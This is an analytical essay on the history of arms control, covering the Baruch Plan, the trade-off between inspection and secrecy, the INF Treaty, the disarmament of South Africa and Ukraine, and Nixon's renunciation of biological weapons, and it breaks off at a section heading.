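In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee turned to a group of consultants in which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer took the lead (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The result is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's wartime science chiefs, had already warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, which was about right.

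The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police a simple ban. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or explosive for a bomb, so inspectors would have had to guess the intentions of engineers doing legal work. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority control the uranium supply and run all the dangerous plants. Any country operating such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

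President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said no great power should be able to veto it. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be little time for debate.

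Baruch also made explicit that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, notes that Acheson's committee had already insisted on moving step by step. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any deal that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

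The proposal to remove the veto may have hurt the plan more than it helped. A great power could resist punishment by force whatever the voting rules, so the change would not have made enforcement much easier. But it gave Moscow reason to fear that a Western majority could authorise a war against it.

### Which side gives something up first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations (*Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past). In July he told the commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that inspection could not guarantee peace (*Atomic Energy Control*, Papers Past). He was willing to let the Security Council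 impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Each plan protected its author and exposed the other side:

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | International control of mines and plants | A ban, and destruction of all bombs within three months |
| **Who is exposed** | The Soviet Union, which opens its territory and stops its programme while America still has bombs | The United States, which has no bombs and cannot check what Soviet scientists are doing |
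| **What could go wrong** | Washington declares the controls inadequate and keeps its bombs | Moscow finishes a bomb in secret |

Disarming in smaller steps could make an agreement worth signing if cheating is caught early. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to the United States if the Soviet Union keeps it, but the United States loses 30 if it destroys all its bombs and the Soviet Union cheats. With a 30% chance of cheating, signing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the United States refuses. If it can disarm in ten equal steps and detects the cheating after the first, it loses only 3, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1.

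But a patient cheat would comply for nine steps and break the agreement at the tenth, when the loss would again be 30. Stages therefore make disarmament much easier to begin than to finish.

They also helped the Soviet Union less than the United States. Baruch wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. Foreign experts would have learned where Soviet mines were long before the last American bomb was gone. Moscow could not have taken that information back if the plan had then collapsed, while the United States could have stopped halfway and still had bombs.

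The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because Moscow could block the plan in the Security Council, but it confirmed how easily the other members could outvote Moscow. The commission kept meeting, and in May 1948 it admitted that it had reached a stalemate.

### Did either side want an agreement?

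There is strong evidence that neither did. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, uses Soviet cables to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. Holloway cautions that the two men did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A reasonable counter-proposal would in any case have helped deny the United States political gains from its nuclear monopoly.

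Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the US administration had given up hope by mid-1946, and that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the United States was also bringing its troops home quickly and saw the bomb as protection against Soviet forces in Europe. Even Britain, which supported the plan in the December vote, secretly decided the next month to build its own bomb.

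Bad faith is an incomplete explanation, though. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three reasons to negotiate, and finds that governments have usually pursued several at once. A government that wants to embarrass its rival might still accept a deal that made it safer. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If that is right, Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected Truman to do. Distrust can produce bad faith, because a government has little reason to make a sincere offer to a rival that seems certain to break the agreement.

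Fearon's commitment problem applies to both sides of the dispute. If the Soviet programme had stopped, the American monopoly would have been more secure, giving Washington a new reason to keep its bombs. If the United States had given up its bombs, a secret Soviet bomb would have become far more valuable. Neither government could bind itself to resist these temptations. Hatz reports one lesson from later research, that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it appears to lock in one country's lead. On this view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other.

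### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Inspection ought to remove much of the need for trust. If foreign inspectors could have gone anywhere in the Soviet Union at any time, the United States would not have had to take Stalin's word. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to inspections, since an arms race wastes money that both could save. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of global GDP.

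Their answer is that inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore works only if inspection is likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state gains more by complying. Inspection must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than attack or build more weapons.

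A simplified example shows how these conditions can conflict. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. The inspected state gains 30 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 if they catch it, so it complies when

q × 20 > (1 − q) × 30

which requires q to be above 60%. The agreement is worth 60 to the inspecting state. An attack would be worth 20 to it without any inspections, and what its inspectors learn adds 50 × q. It keeps the agreement when

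60 > 20 + 50 × q

which requires q to be below 80%. Inspections with a 70% chance of catching a violation satisfy both sides.

Now suppose the forbidden weapons are in the same buildings as many other military secrets, so that the inspectors' information adds 100 × q to the value of an attack. The inspecting state then keeps the agreement only if q is below 40%, but the inspected state still complies only if q is above 60%, so no level of inspection will lead both states to keep the agreement.

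| Chance of catching a violation | Expected gain from cheating | Value of an attack if inspectors learn few secrets | Value of an attack if they learn many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| 70% | −5 | 55 | 90 |
| 90% | −15 | 65 | 110 |

Baruch's emphasis on punishment makes some sense in this light. If the inspected state lost 50 when caught instead of 20, a 37.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, and inspections with a detection chance between 37.5% and 40% would become workable. But the inspected state has to believe it will be punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington typically avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. If the inspecting state in the example punished only half the violations it found, even perfect inspection would fail to deter cheating,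 which would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 with the original loss of 20.

How badly the two conditions conflict depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make nuclear explosive are large, few and slow, so inspectors can learn a great deal about them from a handful of visits. A state can turn the explosive into a bomb quickly and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing, and inspectors would have to enter many military bases to check for it. Weapons that closely resemble civilian products are even harder to inspect, and this problem would be severe for AI systems. A closed country also has more to lose from inspections than one whose newspapers already report on its armed forces and economy.

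By this standard, the Acheson-Lilienthal report was right to concentrate on mines and large plants. But the Soviet Union was very closed, and American planners in 1946 had poor maps of its industry. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a secret American paper from 1963 according to which the Soviets' main worry about inspection was that it would reveal extra information about targets.

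In their theory, rivals could always reach a deal if inspection revealed violations and nothing else, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, a state would discover its rival's arming immediately and could respond as fast as it could without a treaty. This works well for a promise not to build new weapons. But a state that has destroyed its existing bombs may respond much more slowly, as Schelling's warning about rearmament implies, so disarmament may be even harder than the theory suggests.

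### Evidence from three arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the interwar great powers, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count new ones without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors had managed to monitor such factories in Germany after 1918, but Germany had lost the war and had little choice. Britain resisted inspections of its own forces partly because its military stores were dangerously low, and if France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

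In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers on each side, but this required inspections that Moscow rejected and American officials privately disliked. The two countries agreed to similar limits in SALT I in 1972, after satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. Because satellites could see missile silos but could not reliably count the missiles, the negotiators limited launchers instead.

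In Iraq, the conflict between the two conditions may have contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation. That organisation had hidden the old weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. He had reason to fear spies, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

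Coe and Vaynman claim that the 2003 invasion would not have happened without this problem. This claim is harder to establish, because the United States also wanted to remove Saddam, and he planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Another weakness is that much of the evidence consists of officials explaining why they feared inspection, and these explanations may be excuses. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse. Still, the contrasts between battleships and aircraft, and between 1964 and 1972, fit the theory whether or not the officials were sincere.

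### Generals, factories and prestige

The strategic account treats each state as a single decision maker. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) draws on research into why adversaries negotiate at all, a question that comes before verification. Part of the answer lies within each country, where some people benefit from the weapons.

Coe and Vaynman attribute domestic opposition mainly to the risks of inspection. Hawks and doves disagree about how much cheating would go unnoticed, but if inspection were harmless, both could accept as much of it as the most suspicious group demanded. This argument is persuasive for disputes about verification, but it cannot explain resistance to cuts when secrecy is not at stake.

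Local jobs are one cause of such resistance. In 2014 the US Air Force planned to remove fifty missiles from their silos to comply with New START. Senators from states with missile bases lobbied to save the silos, and the Air Force kept the empty ones, whose locations Russia already knew, in working order.

The armed services and weapons laboratories can also demand compensation for supporting a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tied their support for SALT I to new submarines and bombers. To help win Senate votes for New START, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. An agreement may limit one kind of weapon while increasing spending on others.

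Prestige is a harder motive to measure. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, reportedly told colleagues in October 1946 that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on top, because he did not want an American secretary of state to talk down to his successors as James Byrnes had talked down to him. Britain also had a strategic motive, because the US Congress had just cut off nuclear cooperation with other countries. But fear of an American attack played no part in Britain's decision, so a theory about rivals explains it poorly.

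Domestic politics helps to explain what concessions an agreement requires and when a government is ready to make them. But the danger of revealing secrets explains better than domestic politics why the United States and the Soviet Union, with such different political systems, kept failing to agree on inspection in particular.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty relied on the kind of inspection that Moscow had refused for forty years.

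Satellites were not enough this time, because the missiles' launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, the United States had demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union had refused. American agencies then began considering what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. Officials nicknamed the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections altogether.

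A narrower system rescued the treaty. Each side would station inspectors permanently at the gates of just one of the other's missile plants, with shorter visits elsewhere. The Soviet plant was difficult to monitor because it made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles' first stages looked identical. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage inside its closed canister. It could tell the missiles apart, which kept the chance of catching a violation high, while revealing little else about the SS-25.

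Politics in Moscow also mattered, and a leader willing to embarrass the generals may have been as important as the scanner. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about forces in Europe, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The civilian leaders overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the military had opposed inspection mostly to hide its own failings. Coe and Vaynman count the decision as a new assessment of the danger to the state, but it also supports the domestic account, because secrecy had protected the generals more than the country.

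The treaty also required less trust than the Baruch Plan, because each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and so had less to fear from a few hidden missiles.

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban itself had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States did not publicly name the Russian missile until 2017. Governments often hesitate to publish such evidence because a violator can learn from it what to hide next time. Coe and Vaynman compare this problem to the one inspectors create.

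By then the treaty had also become less attractive to both the United States and Russia. China had never joined and had built many missiles with the banned ranges, which American planners wanted to match in Asia. Russian leaders had complained for years that the treaty restrained them while their neighbours armed. The Trump administration announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

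## South Africa and Ukraine after giving up nuclear weapons

The INF Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of other nuclear weapons, whereas South Africa and Ukraine gave up all of theirs in the 1990s. Nobody has invaded South Africa since, while Russia seized part of Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Supporters of disarmament cite South Africa and opponents cite Ukraine, but South Africa had little use for its weapons by the time it dismantled them, and Ukraine could not launch the ones it gave up.

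### South Africa's six bombs

Much of the public record comes from Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons. The government planned seven simple fission bombs and completed six, at a cost of about $200 million over ten years. Its strategy, approved in 1978, had three phases. At first, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Cuban troops in Angola or another enemy threatened its territory, it would secretly tell powers such as the United States. If those powers did not remove the threat, it would announce the weapons or test one underground.

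South Africa's government ruled out using the bombs in battle because it expected massive international retaliation. They were meant more to alarm Washington into helping than to frighten Cuba. The strategy never went beyond its first phase, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a plan for dismantling the bombs. The work began in July 1990 and was nearly finished a year later. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, but de Klerk waited until 24 March 1993 to tell parliament that the bombs had existed.

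The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to check that South Africa had kept no bomb material. This was difficult even with a cooperative government and a small arsenal. The enrichment plant's waste, stored in more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did, and nobody had measured the amount precisely. A small error in the waste figures could have hidden enough uranium for a bomb. The agency spent 21 months comparing the plant's operating records with its declared output before it was satisfied.

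### Threat, isolation or fear of the next government?

Stumpf says South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons mainly because the external threat disappeared. Portugal had withdrawn from Angola and Mozambique in the mid-1970s, and Cuba eventually had 50,000 soldiers in Angola. By the end of the 1980s the danger had eased, and he says the bombs had become superfluous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative likewise credits the departure of Cuban forces, Namibia's independence and the end of the Soviet Union.

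The dates only partly support this. Cuba agreed to leave Angola in December 1988, before de Klerk took office, but the Soviet Union did not dissolve until December 1991, after South Africa had dismantled its bombs. The threat may not explain the start of the programme either. A chronology in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* cites de Klerk's statement that the government decided on a deterrent as early as 1974, before Cuba's build-up in Angola began in 1975. Stumpf puts the official change from peaceful explosives to a deterrent at about 1977, which fits his explanation better.

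Another explanation is that South Africa wanted to end its isolation. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor that was already under international inspection, and for years kept the money South Africa had paid in advance. Stumpf argues that such penalties pushed his country towards the bomb and deprived Washington of what little influence it had. The government saw no point in joining the NPT while apartheid kept the country an outcast anyway. Once de Klerk began political reform, joining offered real benefits, and the wish to end the country's isolation gave him a reason to give up the programme.

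The least flattering explanation for South Africa's disarmament is that the white government did not want the African National Congress (ANC) to inherit nuclear weapons. De Klerk denied this, but The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* doubts that his security officials agreed with him. According to South African History Online, the government also destroyed about 12,000 documents on the programme. Destroying them would have made it harder for a successor to rebuild the bombs, but the government might have done it only to keep the designs from spreading.

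The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, and the next day de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC. This timing makes it hard to separate disarmament from the end of apartheid, but it fits both proposed motives, hope of acceptance abroad and fear of majority rule. These explanations are compatible with the one about a reduced Cuban threat, which former officials have an obvious reason to prefer. The lower threat probably made disarmament safe enough, and reform made it worthwhile and perhaps urgent. South Africa did not have to trust a dangerous neighbour's promises, so its example offers little guidance to a state that does.

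### What Ukraine inherited

Ukraine had such a neighbour. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 4,500 nuclear weapons were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*). Estimates vary, partly because analysts count the bombers' weapons differently. The figures below come from Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), *Interpreting the Bomb*.

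| Weapons in Ukraine in 1991 | Number | Dependence on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear weapons | 2,883 | All in Russia by May 1992 |
| SS-19 missiles | 130, with 6 warheads each | Russia serviced both missiles and warheads |
| SS-24 missiles | 46, with 10 warheads each | Built in Ukraine, but Russia serviced the warheads |
| Long-range bombers | 44, with 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles | Russia serviced the warheads |

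The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the marshal who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics had the authority to launch these weapons. They had agreed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line, but Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" to stop a launch from his territory. The head of the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems said engineers could not add one without Russia's consent.

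It is less clear whether Ukraine could have prevented a launch. In her book *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the historian Mariana Budjeryn concludes that Kravchuk's veto depended on whether the general commanding the missiles chose to consult him. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile would fly without Kravchuk's order. Steven Pifer, one of those diplomats, says retired Russian officers later confirmed to him that Ukrainians alone had guarded the stored warheads. The common objection that Moscow had the launch codes is true, but if Ukrainians alone guarded the warheads, Ukraine might eventually have learned to use them or recycle their uranium. The Kyiv Independent cites a 1990s estimate that Ukraine could have restored a nuclear capability in five to seven years.

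### What keeping the weapons would have required

In February 1993 Ukraine's foreign minister sent the country's leaders *Possible Consequences of Alternative Approaches to Implementation of Ukraine’s Nuclear Policy* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine, 1993), which compared their options. The ministry thought nuclear weapons would give Ukraine great-power status and some security of its own. But the country would need a test range, a network of research institutes, and plants to enrich uranium and make warheads.

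The political risks were at least as serious. Russia might stop servicing the warheads and supplying fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and Western countries might join Russia in imposing sanctions or even a full blockade. The ministry also feared a preventive nuclear attack by a state that misjudged Ukraine's intentions. Pifer adds that Ukraine would have lost Western aid and support for international loans while its economy was shrinking badly.

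The ministry did not estimate the total cost. South Africa spent $200 million, which suggests that a few crude bombs need not be very expensive, but it had its own enrichment plant and worked in secret. Ukraine would have had to build a deterrent while Russia and the United States watched.

The United States was determined that only one nuclear power should emerge from the Soviet collapse. After talks between Russia and Ukraine failed in September 1993, it joined the negotiations, and the three countries reached a deal in January 1994. Ukraine would send its remaining warheads to Russia, which would supply fuel for power stations in exchange for the uranium in them. The United States would fund the destruction of missiles, silos and bombers. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

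### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

The January deal also included security assurances, which the leaders of Russia, Britain, the United States and Ukraine signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994. According to the text in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), the three nuclear powers promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from using or threatening force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
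- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of an attack, or a threatened attack, involving nuclear weapons
- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state
- consult with Ukraine if questions arose about these commitments

None of the three countries promised to defend Ukraine, send it weapons or punish an attacker. Their promise to go to the Security Council did not cover a conventional invasion, and Russia could have vetoed any action against itself. Most of the other points restated duties they already had. The memorandum's English title uses the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use a word usually translated as "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid, but none requires the countries to fight for Ukraine.

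The exchange was also lopsided because Ukraine could not easily get its weapons back, while Russia could break its word whenever its interests changed, which is an example of the commitment problem.

Russia broke its promises in 2014, when it annexed Crimea and stirred up fighting in eastern Ukraine, and again in February 2022, when it invaded. President Vladimir Putin argued in March 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, to which Russia had no such obligations. But the memorandum was a promise to Ukraine, not to a particular government. Britain and the United States did more than they had promised by imposing sanctions on Russia and later sending Ukraine large amounts of military aid.

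Budjeryn told Euromaidan Press that Western governments delayed sending Ukraine new weapons because they feared a Russian nuclear strike there, and that the delay led to many Ukrainian deaths. Russia's nuclear arsenal therefore gave it some protection while it attacked Ukraine, which had given up its own.

### Would a Ukrainian deterrent have prevented the invasions?

Before any of this happened, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter a Russian attack on Ukraine. He wrote that Russia was about three times as powerful as Ukraine and that no Western country would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee. He named Crimea among the disputes that might lead to war.

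Mearsheimer also tried to show that a Ukrainian force could survive a first strike. If a surprise attack destroyed every bomber and 90% of the 176 missiles, 18 missiles with 128 warheads would remain. If only a tenth of those warheads reached Russian cities, the 13 explosions would devastate the country. Moscow could not rule this out, so he expected it to complain loudly and then adjust.

The Harvard scholar Steven Miller opposed a Ukrainian deterrent in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In an extract published by the Belfer Center, he accepts that the arguments for one are serious and look convincing at first. His article nonetheless rejects the view that such weapons would make the region more peaceful and Ukraine safer. Mearsheimer listed four objections that an opponent might raise:

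1. Other states might copy Ukraine.
2. Ukraine might lack the skill to manage the weapons and protect them from attack.
3. Russia might react with force.
4. Deterrence might fail and lead to nuclear war.

Ukrainian politicians seem to have preferred Mearsheimer's article to Miller's. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that an organisation gave members of parliament translations of both, and that the next day the members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

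Even so, Mearsheimer was wrong to predict that Ukraine would keep the weapons. Sinovets and Budjeryn find little sign that its leaders seriously considered using them to deter Russia. When Kravchuk's defence council discussed the arsenal with nuclear experts in April 1992, they talked mostly about how to dismantle it safely and what Ukraine should get in return. Kravchuk's government claimed ownership of the weapons mainly to demand compensation and security guarantees. Some Ukrainians wanted a harder line. Yuriy Kostenko, a minister at the time, later called the handover a fatal mistake and blamed officials who still treated Russia as a "big brother".

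Budjeryn's history shows a weakness in Mearsheimer's calculation. The eighteen surviving missiles would have deterred Russia only if it believed that Ukraine could launch them, and in 1993 Russia had good reason to doubt this. Developing that ability would have taken Ukraine several dangerous years. When Ukraine suspended the transfer of tactical weapons in early 1992, Russian officials threatened that those still in the country "may be destroyed at their current locations", according to Pifer and colleagues.

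The two sides of the debate disagree most about those years. Suppose an attempt to keep the weapons had a 30% chance of producing a working force, a 20% chance of provoking an earlier Russian attack, and a 50% chance of failing under sanctions without a war. If a working force was 80% likely to prevent the 2022 invasion, the attempt would have prevented it in 24% of cases and caused an earlier war in 20%. That makes the attempt a bad choice, especially if the earlier war might have been nuclear. If the chance of an early attack was only 5%, which is closer to Mearsheimer's view, the attempt looks much better.

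A working nuclear arsenal would probably have been more useful to Ukraine in 2022 than in 2014. In 2022, Russian leaders planning to capture Kyiv would have had to expect that a government facing destruction might use everything it had. In 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took Crimea with very little shooting. A Ukrainian threat to respond with a nuclear strike would have been much less believable then, because Russia could have destroyed Ukraine in return. Even Russia's arsenal does not protect all of its territory, as Ukrainian troops showed when they invaded the Kursk region in August 2024.

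The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Mearsheimer's claim. A secure arsenal under Ukrainian control would probably have made a full-scale invasion much less likely, but Ukraine never had one and might not have survived the attempt to build one. In *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (2016), Budjeryn calls the popular story of weapons exchanged for broken promises a "facile narrative that omits important facts". But the promises did not protect Ukraine. Pifer writes that the outcome could well have been different if leaders in Kyiv had seriously expected a Russian invasion.

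### What other governments learned

Libya gave up much less than Ukraine. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to end his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. He had equipment for enriching uranium but was probably years from having a bomb. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes. Nuclear weapons would not have prevented the revolt, but they might have made NATO more reluctant to intervene.

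North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. The attack cannot have been North Korea's original reason for wanting nuclear weapons, since the country had already tested them in 2006 and 2009. But it gave the leadership another reason to reject similar offers and a useful argument for keeping its weapons.

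Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. Iran had enriched uranium to a level close to weapons grade but had not built a bomb. Other governments could conclude that they should finish a weapon quickly and in secret, or that it is safer not to start. North Korea's survival supports the first conclusion, but attacking its early programme was unusually risky because its artillery could do severe damage to Seoul. Most states without nuclear weapons have never faced an attack of this kind, because they have no programme to destroy.

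The American Foreign Service Association's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?* argues that a bad outcome in Ukraine would make nuclear weapons more attractive to countries with dangerous neighbours, while a good one would strengthen the case for relying on conventional defence and allies.

Ukraine would have great difficulty becoming a nuclear power again. In a 2014 survey, 49% of Ukrainians wanted this, up from an earlier high of 33% in 1994. But in an interview with Meduza (2024), Budjeryn called claims that Ukraine could build a simple bomb within months greatly oversimplified. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Ukraine would have to leave the NPT and expel inspectors, or try to deceive them. Either way, it would lose the Western support on which its defence depends.

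### Why the states that disarm are a misleading sample

Williams (2026) observes in *Disarmament by Replacement* that states "have almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". South Africa no longer needed its bombs, and Ukraine had a weak claim to weapons it could not launch. The United States, China and Pakistan, by contrast, control their arsenals and still see strong reasons to keep them.

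Disarmament can look safer than it is if most of the states that disarm were already safe. Suppose a threatened state has a 30% chance of being invaded without nuclear weapons and a 5% chance with them, while a safe state has a 2% chance either way. If 95 of every 100 states that disarm are safe, about 3.4% of the disarmed states will be invaded. If only threatened states keep their weapons, 5% of those states will be invaded. The disarmed states look safer, even though disarming makes a threatened state six times as likely to be invaded.

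Considering only Ukraine, the most dramatic case, leads to the opposite error. *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* notes that people seldom ask whether Belarus and Kazakhstan should have kept the weapons on their territory. Both gave them up and received similar assurances in Budapest. Russia has invaded neither, but this doesn't show that the assurances worked, because Belarus is Russia's close ally and Kazakhstan has taken care to avoid an open break with Moscow.

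## The renunciation of biological weapons

Unlike Ukraine, which could not launch the missiles it inherited, the United States had full control of the biological weapons it renounced in November 1969. No treaty required the decision, and the United States did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The case therefore looks like a counterexample to the view that states give up only weapons they no longer want, but that depends on how much the United States still valued its biological weapons and why President Richard Nixon gave them up.

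### Nixon's decision

Biological weapons spread organisms that cause disease. The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War and had its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s its arsenal included anthrax and tularaemia (rabbit fever) for use against people, and fungi for use against wheat and rice.

In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons, according to document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. He also wanted officials to stop using one abbreviation for both programmes. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether and limited the biological programme to defensive research, such as immunisation. For chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not use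 them first, so it kept its nerve gas for retaliation. American forces also went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Many officers doubted that germs would be useful in war, because an infected soldier can keep fighting for days before falling ill and a change in the wind can carry the germs back towards the attacker. But secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Ed Regis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were reluctant to close off any option. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, suggests in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that they worried about the precedent a ban would set.

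The United States already had nuclear weapons, which were a more dependable way to retaliate. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, later recalled Nixon saying that if anyone used germs on the Americans, "we'll nuke 'em".

Meselson's argument was about cost. When he visited Fort Detrick in 1963, a colonel told him that a building there had a 10,000-gallon tank for making anthrax, which would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, because a country that could afford thousands of nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from introducing a weapon of similar power that almost anyone could afford. The review in Issues in Science and Technology also finds fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" a plausible motive for Nixon's decision. It finds Regis's suggestion that Nixon was reacting to the death of 3,000 sheep near a test site in Utah less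 convincing, because nerve gas, a chemical weapon, had killed them.

Moral revulsion is harder to separate from public relations. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon spoke of outlawing weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" and warned that germ warfare might cause global epidemics, though the agents in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person. He later complained to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that people had praised his administration "for all the wrong things", including germs.

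Concern for Nixon's reputation helped decide the policy on toxins, which are poisons made by living things that chemists can also synthesize. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them all, Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemists, and the State Department wanted to keep none. In a memo, Meselson borrowed a Washington Post editorial's question of how a president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that the section on the president's credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway. Nixon renounced them all in February 1970, giving up weapons that had little value to him.

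### A ban without inspectors

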